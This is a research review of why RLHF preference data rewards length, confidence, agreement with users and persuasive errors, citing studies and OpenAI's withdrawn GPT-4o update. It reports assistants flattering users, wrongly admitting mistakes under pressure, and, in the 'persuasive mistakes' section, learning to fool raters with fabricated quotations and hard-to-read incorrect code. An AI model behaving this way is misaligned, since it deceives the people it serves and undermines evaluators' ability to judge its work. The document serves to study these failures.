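Raters earned $28 to $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. At least ten of them judged each of 2,582 shared prompts, so researchers can compare how different people judge the same prompt. A subset of 2,215 raters is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity within each country.

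A drawback of asking for varied answers is that the developer, or the model that writes them, decides which differences the raters get to judge. An instruction to represent diverse values will produce answers that differ in values, and some of them may be answers that few users would want. Zhang and colleagues kept an ordinary Llama answer in each opening set of four, which lets raters reject the other three.

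### Representative panels and individual choices

No study here directly measured how well age, gender or ethnicity predicts which answer a person will choose, but indirect evidence suggests they predict it weakly. People within a country differ widely, and so do people who ask the same question. In PRISM-X, some raters talked to a model prompted only with demographic facts about them, such as their age, gender and employment status, and gave it an average of 52 out of 100. With a summary of the rater's past preferences added, the average was 59, roughly what the untuned model scored with no information about the rater. The individual model scored 65. This comparison partly tests how well a fairly small Llama model predicts people's tastes from such facts, and the prompted models' short answers also counted against them.

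The composition of a panel matters even when demographics only weakly predict each rater's choices. Suppose 55% of younger people prefer answer A and 55% of older people prefer answer B. Knowing someone's age would let you guess their choice correctly 55% of the time, hardly better than tossing a coin. But the majority of a large panel would reliably pick A if its members were young and B if they were older. A developer who trains one model for everybody therefore has reason to avoid a panel drawn from only one age group.

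A representative panel corrects that kind of error at modest cost, and the case for it seems strongest for age, where Petrova and colleagues found the largest differences. But it corrects only for the characteristics that the researchers matched. PRISM's American sample resembles the census in age, gender and ethnicity, but everyone in it had signed up to do paid studies online. And when a developer pools the choices, a group that makes up a tenth of the panel still has only about a tenth of the influence. To serve that group well, the developer would need more comparisons from each person and a record of who made them. The developer could then also learn from people's own choices instead of guessing from their age or ethnicity. Raters in PRISM-X found it more acceptable for an assistant to learn from their explicit judgements than to infer their tastes from passive sources such as demographics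 or chat history.

Kirk and colleagues also argue that justice requires wide participation, because people who will live with these systems should have a say in how the systems behave. That argument holds even if a broader panel would choose the same answers. They acknowledge that PRISM gives people only a little of that say, because its raters had no power to change the models that companies release.

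## Why longer answers are preferred

Assistants tend to write longer answers after RLHF. Researchers had noticed this by 2020 and mostly dismissed it as a side effect of the training procedure. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much of the apparent improvement came from length, using a 7-billion-parameter Llama model and three sets of preference pairs. The WebGPT pairs record people's choices between long answers to questions. The Stack pairs come from a technical question site, where the answer with more upvotes counts as the preferred one. A language model wrote the RLCD pairs after being prompted for a good answer and a bad one.

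| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer won | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the score gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on the preference model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, trained on length alone | 56% | 59% | 64% |

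To separate the effect of length from other effects, the researchers sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each band. On WebGPT, only 2% of the gain in the preference model's score remained. That figure rests on few answers, because training made answers so much longer that few bands contained answers from both before and after. When training kept the assistant closer to its starting point, still only 15% of the gain remained. On Stack, more than half remained, perhaps because answers were already near the length limit before training and had little room to grow.

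Singhal and colleagues then replaced the preference model with a formula that ignores content and rewards an answer for being close to a target length:

reward = 1 − |length / target − 1|

Assistants trained on this formula beat the starting model about as often as assistants trained on the preference model did. The judges were language models imitating raters, and they may favour length themselves, but a preference for length alone can't explain the whole result. On WebGPT, the assistant trained on the formula averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the starting model averaged 141 tokens and won only 48%. The researchers suspect that the penalty for drifting from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the assistant learned to lengthen its answers by describing things more fully. Without that penalty, its answers averaged 167 tokens and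 won 53%.

### How a slight skew becomes a large change

The WebGPT data had the weakest skew towards longer answers, yet length dominated training on it more than on any other dataset. This is partly because a preference model can detect length more easily than accuracy. The WebGPT preference model predicted people's choices correctly only 61.5% of the time, so it had learned little about what they liked besides length. Among answers to the same prompt, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, which means length accounted for about half of their variation. Singhal and colleagues followed each pair through training and found that the model's predictions for most pairs stayed close to even. Its strong predictions mostly favoured the longer answer, even in pairs where people had chosen the shorter one.

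Training the assistant then magnifies the skew. Suppose length is the only thing the preference model can detect. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 55.7% win rate gives the longer answer a lead of log(0.557/0.443), or 0.23 points. Reinforcement learning weighs the score against a penalty, of strength β, for drifting from the original model. The best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), then rescales the results to sum to 1. With the β of 0.04 that Singhal and colleagues used, a lead of 0.23 multiplies the odds of the longer answer over the shorter one by about 300. The assistant would therefore almost never write the shorter answer, even though people preferred it 44% of the time.

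Real training stops well short of that point, and real scores depend on more than length. Still, the calculation fits the researchers' results. Tripling β to 0.12 lowers the calculated factor from 300 to about 7, and when the researchers made that change, the average WebGPT answer shrank from 230 tokens to 120.

Much of the extra length seems to have been worthless. In another run, the researchers rescaled the preference model's scores during training, and the answers averaged 128 tokens. The judges preferred these to the 230-token answers 49% of the time.

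### What PRISM's raters rewarded

In PRISM's opening survey, raters scored how much various qualities mattered to them, but length was not on the list. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed 29,347 of the ratings these people gave to answers. They compared answers that the same person had rated for the same prompt, and adjusted for which model wrote each answer and where it appeared on the screen.

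Of the twelve features measured, length had the strongest association with ratings. An answer one standard deviation longer scored 5.56 points higher out of 100. The same increase in closeness in meaning to the prompt was associated with a gain of 3.69 points, and in the use of lists and headings with a gain of 1.93. Refusals and disclaimers were associated with ratings 2.14 points lower.

The relative importance that raters gave to qualities such as factuality and creativity didn't predict how much they favoured long answers. However, raters whose comments in earlier conversations had asked for shorter answers gave less weight to length in later ones. Text-matching rules found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and for longer answers from 24%. Both figures are probably too low, because an independent coder's check suggested that the rules caught only about a fifth of these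 requests.

Raters also differed in how much they preferred longer answers. Chen and colleagues estimated that an extra standard deviation of length raised the average person's rating by 0.23 standard deviations, with a spread of 0.17 between people. If the individual effects follow a bell curve, about one rater in eleven prefers shorter answers, other things being equal.

With a median of six conversations per person, it is hard to tell who that rater is. A simple model that ignored the rater's identity put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. Adding personal information (demographics, stated priorities, comments and past ratings) improved this by at most 0.13 percentage points. A more flexible model without personal information improved it by 1.11 points. On data like PRISM's, a developer would therefore gain more from a better general model than from tailoring scores to each rater. Asking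 people directly how long they want answers to be may work better than asking about abstract qualities, though Chen and colleagues didn't test that.

The median answer in their sample had only 57 words. Preferring 90 words to 57 is often perfectly reasonable.

### Padding and content

Length bias means preferring longer answers beyond what their extra content justifies, so a link between length and ratings doesn't establish it. Some of the PRISM results suggest that raters were responding to content. Length mattered more when the prompt was long or the topic was controversial, where there is usually more to cover. Raters also judged longer answers to be more "factual and informative", but the survey combined the two qualities in one question, and a longer answer may well be more informative without being more factual.

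The right length for an answer depends on the request. The rater guidelines for *HelpSteer3-Preference* define verbosity relative to the prompt, so two answers of equal length can get different marks. If someone asks a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while an answer that repeats the question and adds an explanation is verbose. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) measures how much longer an answer is than the shortest adequate answer. The excess includes restated prompts, generic caveats and openings such as "Great question!"

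*Judging the Judges* (2026) tested length bias directly in five language models acting as judges, by varying length and content separately. In one set of 50 pairs, the longer answer added mostly filler. In another set, the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off. A judge that chose by length alone would pick the longer answer in both sets. All five models could recognise the complete answers, and Claude's choices depended least on length itself. Claude chose the complete answer 96% of the time, but slightly favoured the shorter answer when the difference was filler.

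Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, ran a similar test on people. They took 100 questions from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models, and had GPT-4o write a longer and a shorter version of each answer, changing as little else as possible. Three paid participants judged each pair. When ties are left out, the majority chose the longer version only 33.7% of the time. Four preference models chose it 60.1% of the time on average.

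So people can dislike padding while a preference model fitted to human choices rewards it, probably because longer answers in its training data often contained more. But these participants were probably more careful than most raters, since they judged at most three pairs each, had to justify every choice, and had passed a screening test for AI tasks. The rewriting may also have made the long versions clumsy. In the researchers' example, a plain sentence about the benefits of exercise becomes a convoluted one about "muscular fortification through resistance training", which a reader might reject at any length.

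Lists are a different case because people chose answers rewritten in a more structured format about as often as preference models did, which was 89.5% of the time. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 pairs from the models' training data and found that when only one answer used a list, it was the chosen answer 65.5% of the time. The models seem to have learned a preference that people share, though it could still produce lists where an argument needs connected prose.

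### Datasets with little length difference

In two other datasets, Bansal and colleagues found no discernible difference in average length between chosen and rejected answers, whether crowdworkers or GPT-3.5 made the choice. But one small model wrote all the answers, with a limit of 128 tokens, so raters could rarely choose between a short answer and a very long one.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) analysed Anthropic's published comparisons, which include 160,800 training pairs. The chosen answers were on average 2.87 words, or about 16 characters, longer than the rejected ones, and most differences in length were close to zero. The dataset also includes comparisons about harm, in which a brief refusal may win, and these could hide a preference for length in the comparisons about helpfulness.

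These results are good evidence that raters don't simply pick the longer answer, but weaker evidence that length does no harm in training, since a skew of 55.7% was enough to do harm on WebGPT. The harm depends on how much the preference model relies on length, and it may rely on length heavily if the other reasons for people's choices are hard to learn.

### Removing length from the data or the score

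Singhal and colleagues balanced the data by discarding pairs until, at every size of length gap, the longer answer won as often as the shorter one. This worked well on Stack, where the trained assistant's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and the judges preferred them 57% of the time. On WebGPT the correlation between score and length disappeared, but the preference model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than chance. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62 and the assistant got worse.

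They had more success adding pairs in which an answer to the prompt, even a rejected one, was labelled better than an answer to an unrelated prompt. Such pairs train the preference model to favour relevant answers. On WebGPT, the added pairs halved the correlation with length without reducing accuracy.

Another approach is to have one part of the preference model account for length so that the rest can learn about quality. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) divides the model's features between separate components during training. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a small second model to learn how the score depends on length. That relation needn't be a straight line, since going from 20 words to 100 may raise the score much more than going from 500 to 580.

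Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, corrected preference models that were already trained. A preference model's last layer computes the score from a long list of numbers, h, that represents the answer. The researchers averaged these lists for wordy correct answers and for concise ones, and took the difference as the direction of wordiness, p. After scaling p to length 1, they replaced h with

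h − (p · h)p

which removes whatever part of h lies in that direction.

The test used school maths problems with concise correct answers of about 171 words, padded versions of those answers of about 477 words, and incorrect answers of about 184 words. An older preference model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when it was concise, but usually picked it when it was padded. Several newer models, whose developers had selected training data to reduce length bias, sometimes scored an incorrect answer above a correct one because the correct one was wordy. The correction reduced both faults without making the models less accurate on concise answers.

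**Adjusting public rankings.** Chatbot Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, so a model can climb by writing longer answers. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) describes how the site's researchers added terms for length and formatting. For length alone, the formula becomes

P(A chosen over B) = σ(s_A − s_B + γ(ℓ_A − ℓ_B))

where s is a model's strength, ℓ is the length of its answer, and γ is the advantage that length brings. The votes determine s and γ together, and the ranking uses only s. The researchers had wondered why GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low compared with their own experience, and the adjustment did change the order. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, later added emoji and emotional tone. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival ranking that also adjusts for how long an answer takes to load.

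The adjusted ranking estimates how a vote would go if both answers had the same length and formatting. Like the adjustment for length in PRISM-X, it may overcorrect, because γ also includes the effect of any quality that tends to accompany length. The adjustment doesn't change the votes themselves, so a developer who trains on them still has to deal with the bias.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to teach preference models not to favor padding by training them on counterfactual examples. They had GPT-4o lengthen rejected answers, then paired each one with the original chosen answer, which was labeled as better. After training on 1,000 such pairs, the models chose padded answers about 15 points less often, but their disagreement with people's majority choices fell by only 3.4 points, which could easily be chance. The drop was likely small because the rejected answers had already been rejected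 before they were lengthened, so a model can fit many of the new pairs without learning about padding. The method worked better for vague answers, where disagreement fell by nearly 23 points. For lists and flattery, disagreement rose slightly.

These remedies are also awkward to test. *BiasReducer* (2026) collects Chatbot Arena pairs in which people chose the shorter answer, although the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A preference model with length bias will do badly on these pairs, but one that always picks the shorter answer would get a perfect score.

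### Correcting one bias and strengthening another

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Bias Substitution* that removing one bias from a score can push the assistant towards another. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a penalty for each token from the preference model's score. With the largest penalty, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, but the assistant's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions with open answers, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Training without the penalty didn't change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused these effects.

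One plausible explanation is that hedging adds words. "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" is about nine tokens, so the largest penalty would subtract 0.72 points for it. Preference models already tend to give hedged answers lower scores, so dropping the phrase could raise the assistant's score in two ways.

This shift can happen even if the preference model rewards confidence as much as before. Suppose it gives one point for each standard deviation of length and one for each standard deviation of confidence. In the starting model's answers, the two have a correlation of −0.5, because hedged answers tend to be longer. With bell-shaped distributions and a drift penalty of strength 1, training raises both by half a standard deviation, since rewarding either one also tends to lower the other. If the developer removes the points for length, confidence rises by a full standard deviation.

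Now suppose the correlation in the starting model is +0.5. Training on the original score would raise confidence by 1.5 standard deviations, and removing the points for length would reduce the increase to 1. The same correction to the same preference model therefore makes one assistant more overconfident and another less so.

Lamparth and colleagues use this dependence on the starting model to prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can show whether a correction will succeed, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. They construct four starting models for which every such test gives the same result but the correction has different outcomes. To find out whether a correction works, a developer has to train assistants with and without it, then compare their quality and other habits.

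| | Other habits stay the same | Another unwanted habit changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Success | Success with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No practical effect | Substitution |
| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The language-model experiment falls in the bottom right cell. It is strong evidence that a length penalty can do damage, but more tentative evidence that overconfidence caused the errors. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 15 points, and shorter answers may have left out reasoning that helped the model get the facts right. The preference model was also one of the newer ones that Fein and colleagues had tested, so it may have had little length bias to remove.

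Lamparth and colleagues also retested a published correction that fits a curve of score against length across many prompts and subtracts it from the scores. On one benchmark, this cut the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037. But a developer who picks the best of several answers compares answers to the same prompt, and in that comparison the correction made all four of the newer preference models favour shorter answers. For three of them, this new bias was stronger than the original one. Some prompts call for longer answers than others, and a curve fitted to all prompts together captures both that difference and the bias.

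Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting such biases and found none that reported enough to rule out one bias being replaced by another. Five showed answer quality falling in at least one setting. Another twelve reported that trained or selected answers had improved, but didn't track enough other habits. The rest never measured the quality of the resulting answers. None of the 30 checked whether the assistant had become more confident.

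The researchers recommend testing a correction on at least two different starting models and recording length, confidence and sycophancy each time, because these habits can be linked in unexpected ways. When eight language models answered people describing personal conflicts on Reddit, the answers that took the writer's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so rewarding brevity might encourage taking the user's side. Sycophancy didn't change significantly in the length-penalty experiment, but a developer would have to measure it to know that, and the recommended test would still miss changes in habits it doesn't record.

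## Why confident, agreeable and persuasive answers are preferred

Checking whether an answer is true usually takes much longer than reading it, so a paid rater with more answers to rate has a reason to judge it by how it sounds. Researchers have tested whether raters and preference models favor answers that sound confident, agree with the user, or are persuasive but wrong.

### Confident answers

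In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of answers from several language models. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do everyday tasks. For some answers, the model was told to write assertively, as if it knew the subject well. For others, it was told to be cautious and uncertain, as if the topic were unfamiliar, or to use simple or complex language. Crowdworkers from Prolific judged 1,500 of these answers without seeing the instructions. One group scored overall quality from 1 to 5, another marked errors such as false statements and repetition, and a third scored assertiveness and complexity.

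Quality had a correlation of 0.68 with assertiveness and 0.53 with complexity. A model that writes as if it doesn't know the topic may also write a worse answer, so these correlations alone don't show that tone misled anyone. For example, one cautious answer to a question about making sloe gin began by admitting ignorance and then explained how to make ordinary gin, so any rater who marked it down was right to do so.

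The crowdworkers' error marks are better evidence, because Hosking and colleagues checked 300 of the answers themselves. They found more factual errors than the crowdworkers had reported, and the gap was larger for assertive answers and smaller for cautious ones. The researchers found fewer errors in cautious answers than in answers written without any instruction about tone, while the crowdworkers reported more. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers knew what they were testing for, so they weren't neutral judges, and they left out refusals, which the cautious instruction had raised from 3.5% of answers to 24%.

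Complex language did not mislead the crowdworkers in the same way. They marked factual errors about as often in complex answers as in simpler ones, although the researchers found fewer errors in the complex answers. So raters don't seem to take every impressive style as a sign of truth.

In an earlier round with 900 answers, the same team had one group of raters mark errors and another score quality by whatever criteria they liked. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Raters also agreed more about refusals than about facts (0.94 against 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement), possibly because they can see a refusal at once but have to look up a fact.

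In existing preference data, raters were less likely to choose answers that expressed doubt, but no more likely to choose answers that declared certainty. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) searched four datasets, including Anthropic's and WebGPT's, for phrases such as "I'm certain" and "I'm not sure". Expressions of doubt appeared in 5.02% of rejected answers and 4.47% of chosen ones. Expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected answers (2.95% against 2.72%). In direct comparisons, raters chose hedged answers 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than emphatic ones.

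That is consistent with the results on assertiveness, because people treat a plain statement as a confident one. In another experiment, Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to hard questions about capital cities and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They said they would rely on the answer for nearly 90% of the plain openings, about the same as for openings that declared certainty, and would look it up for about 90% of the hedged ones.

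Penalising doubt can be reasonable. When researchers prompted nine language models from 2023 to say how sure they were, 32% of the hedged answers were right, compared with 53% of the emphatic ones. A rater who can't check an answer and prefers the one without a hedge will therefore be right more often than not. This preference causes problems in training because an assistant can drop the hedge without improving the answer.

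### What preference models do with confidence

Zhou and colleagues also tested a public preference model trained on those four datasets. They gave it questions about capital cities, each with only the opening words of an answer and no city named. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one 99.7% of the time, although the preference in the data was slight. These fragments are very unlike the answers in the training data, so the scores can't be reliably converted to probabilities. Still, the model had clearly learned to give hedged wording lower scores, even when there was no answer to judge.

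Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, ran a similar test with numbers. They took pairs of answers from the RewardBench test and added a line stating the answer's confidence from 0 to 10. Between two copies of the same answer, the preference models consistently favoured the one with a score of 7 to 10 over the one with 0 to 3, whether the answer was the better or the worse of its pair. When the worse answer had a high score and the better answer had a low one, the models picked the worse answer much more often than they did without scores.

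Preference data rarely include such numbers, so the models can't have learned this directly from raters. They probably learned it from ordinary wording and carried it over to numbers.

The fault persists in newer preference models. Fein and colleagues tested four recent models and the older one that Zhou's team had used. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers to questions about maths, general knowledge and reasoning. All five models scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge than with it. When the hedge was added to the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking it fell by 22.6% on average. The team's correction for wordiness also reduced this penalty when they used it to remove the direction that represents hedging from the models' internal numbers. After the correction, each model tended to score direct wording higher on questions where it had ranked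 the unhedged answers correctly, and hedged wording higher where it had ranked them wrongly.

Leng and colleagues tried retraining instead. They made two copies of every chosen and every rejected answer, one with high stated confidence and one with low, and trained the preference model further with

loss = −log σ(r_chosen, high − r_chosen, low) − log σ(r_rejected, low − r_rejected, high)

The first term rewards confidence in chosen answers and the second rewards doubt in rejected ones. A Llama 3 assistant trained against the corrected model matched its stated confidence to its accuracy better than one trained the ordinary way. On school maths problems, the error in its stated confidence fell by 6.44 points and its accuracy rose by 2.73 points.

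This loss treats the raters' choices as correct. If raters chose a mistaken answer because it sounded sure, the retrained model would learn that confidence is appropriate there. The method stops a preference model from rewarding confidence everywhere, but it can't correct cases where tone misled the raters.

### Answers that agree with the user

Anthropic's researchers suspected that preference data might also explain sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested. When a user doubted an answer and asked "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

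To look for a cause, they had GPT-4 compare the answers in 15,000 pairs from Anthropic's 2022 helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Each φ is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if answer B has more, and 0 if they have it equally. Each α is the feature's weight. This simple formula predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, while a preference model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data predicted around 72%.

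With all else equal, no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest features, and truthful answers were also more likely to be chosen. A shift from 50% to 56% corresponds to a lead of log(0.56/0.44), or 0.24 points, in a preference model's score. Longer answers had about the same advantage in the WebGPT data, and training amplified that slight skew until answers were more than twice as long. Training could amplify agreement in the same way if the preference model detects it as easily as it detects length.

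But an answer should agree with the user when the user is right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with claims that needed correcting. They had a language model identify the claims in users' messages, judge whether each was valid, and score how far each answer agreed with it. The model's judgement of whether agreement was inappropriate matched the majority view of three researchers on 92% of 299 test items.

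The table shows how often the chosen answer was more agreeable than the alternative, minus how often it was less agreeable, in percentage points.

| User's claim | Anthropic's helpful and harmless data | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
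| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Low stakes | +12.5 | +7.8 | +1.0 |
| High stakes | +2.9 | +16.3 | +1.8 |

Raters' overall preference for agreement is modest, and much of it is for agreement with claims that deserved it. In all three datasets, the two answers most often agreed with the user to the same degree. In Anthropic's data and Chatbot Arena, chosen answers were only slightly more likely than rejected ones to contain agreement that the grader judged inappropriate.

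Chatbot Arena, where visitors judge answers to their own questions, is the exception to the reassuring pattern. Its voters leaned most strongly towards agreement when the claim was invalid and concerned morals or relationships. The crowdworkers in Anthropic's data, who wrote their messages as part of a job, leaned towards agreement much less in such cases and when the stakes were high. People may enjoy being told they are right about a real quarrel with a friend more than about one they invented for paid work. But the datasets differ in other ways too. Two different models usually wrote the answers in a Chatbot Arena pair, so the more agreeable answer may also have come from the better model. Community Alignment is Meta's own dataset, and its small gaps could reflect how its answers were written as well as who judged them.

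Rewarding agreement can cause harm even when raters have good reasons for it. If most claims in the data are valid, a preference model can do well by learning to reward agreement in general, and then also reward agreement with false claims.

Fein and colleagues found signs of this in the five preference models. They used only questions on which a model had given the right option the highest score, and then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The four recent models favoured the wrong suggestion 24%, 31%, 43% and 58% of the time, and the older one 63%. The correction that worked for hedging couldn't reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also reducing agreement with right ones or causing other problems, so the models apparently represent both kinds of agreement in much the same way.

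### Convincing answers to mistaken users

Sharma and colleagues then tested whether a well-written falsehood could be preferred to a true answer. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the user and kept the one an Anthropic preference model scored highest. They compared that answer with a bare correction and with one that explained why the user was wrong.

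For 95% of the misconceptions, the preference model behind Claude 2 scored an answer that agreed with the misconception above a correction that gave no reasons. This is partly an effect of detail, since the agreeing answer gave many reasons. When the correction included an explanation, the model usually scored it above the agreeing answer, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. This second result is more worrying because both answers contained an argument. The test was severe, though, with falsehoods selected from thousands of attempts and difficulty set by the probability Claude 2 gave to the misconception being true.

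Five crowdworkers also compared each answer that agreed with a misconception against a correction that explained the mistake. They had no internet access or fact-checking tools. They usually chose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These crowdworkers weren't the users who held the mistaken belief, so flattery can't explain their errors. They had to decide which argument was sound, and sometimes they found the false one more convincing.

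Using the Claude 2 preference model to choose the best of up to 32 answers reduced two kinds of sycophancy: changing an answer to fit the user's belief, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But during reinforcement learning against the same model, repeating the user's mistake became more common, and so did adjusting feedback on a piece of writing to match whether the user liked it. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so raters' choices can't be the only cause. Training on the PRISM ratings also made answers somewhat more sycophantic, as scored by a language model.

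When the researchers simply added a request for truthful answers to the start of the conversation that the preference model read, the model chose less sycophantic answers. This suggests that it had learned more about truth than its ordinary scores reflected.

### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

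OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early explanation of why an update to GPT‑4o made the model sycophantic. The update combined several changes, including an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, acknowledged that it "focused too much on short-term feedback".

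A small change in the weights given to two reward signals can reverse which answer training favours. Suppose the main signal scores a frank answer 1 point above a flattering one, while a signal based on users' clicks scores the flattering answer 2 points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the frank answer leads by 0.7 points. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the flattering answer leads by 0.2 points, and training starts to favour it.

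OpenAI named users' clicks, not paid raters' choices, as a contributing factor. If paid raters' judgements made up much of the primary signal, they may even have been limiting flattery, which would fit the difference between Chatbot Arena's voters and Anthropic's crowdworkers. This is speculation, because OpenAI did not say what made up the primary signal or publish measurements that separate the effect of the clicks from that of the other changes.

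OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the users' positive response. The user trial relied partly on thumbs-up clicks and side-by-side choices, so it was likely to share the bias of the feedback used in training. OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems even when user trials look good.

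### Persuasive mistakes

If raters sometimes approve convincing errors, training on their approval could teach an assistant to make its errors more convincing. Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), using two tasks with known correct answers.

In the reading task, an assistant chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people hired through Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could consult the passage, and they earned $3 if they were right and $1.50 if they were wrong. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write tests and run the code. Each task used 250 questions, and the raters didn't know whether an answer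 came from the assistant before or after RLHF.

The researchers trained two assistants for the reading task. One learned from a preference model fitted to people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other from a model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. There were too few human judgements of programs to fit a preference model, so the researchers rewarded the programming assistant for passing the two easiest tests for each problem. This imitated the raters, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot.

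| | Reading, judgements of arguments | Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in share of answers that raters approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Wrong answers that raters approved, before and after | 41.0%, 65.1% | 46.7%, 70.2% | 29.6%, 47.9% |
| Raters' wrong verdicts overall, before and after | 42.9%, 58.5% | 40.8%, 48.2% | 31.3%, 45.7% |

Accuracy barely changed in any of the three cases. After training on judgements of arguments, raters in the reading task did worse than chance.

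Before training, the assistant sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. After training, its arguments were consistent and its invented evidence was more believable. One argument about free access to research journals contained a made-up quotation with precise economic figures, and a rater cited those figures as a reason to agree. The assistant's incorrect programs also became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic. In the researchers' examples, these programs passed all of the three to five tests that raters wrote, whereas incorrect programs from before training usually failed the first test.

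The three-minute limit gave raters time to read only about a fifth of a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or perhaps 3,750 words, which take 15 minutes to read at 250 words a minute. Raters used the full three minutes both before and after the assistant was trained, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained assistant's programs (558 seconds against 540), so neither group was trying less hard. The limit made them rely on the argument to decide where to look and what to believe.

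The time limit can explain why the raters who judged the results missed the errors, but not why the assistant learned to make them, because the people whose judgements of arguments were used in training had no limit. The researchers also didn't vary the limit, so the experiment can't show how much better the raters would have done with ten minutes or an hour.

### A dispute over the reading experiment

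Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the assistant in the reading task usually lacked the text it needed to work out the right answer. The program cut each passage to a few hundred tokens during training, and GPT-4o judged that 86–88% of the shortened passages no longer contained enough to answer the question. The preference models were not given the passage, so they could reward an argument only for how it sounded. After training, the assistant gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

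Chandna and colleagues then retrained an assistant against the Chatbot Arena preference model, this time with the full passages and a newer language model that reasoned before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, while the original assistant's had stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but again shortened the passages for the assistant and hid them from the preference model, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it did not fall as the preference model's score rose. So the missing passages account for most of the difference in accuracy.

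Wen's team defended the setup as realistic in a reply printed with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They argued that shortening long texts is common where computing power is limited, and that hiding the passage from the preference model imitates raters who don't have time to check a long source.

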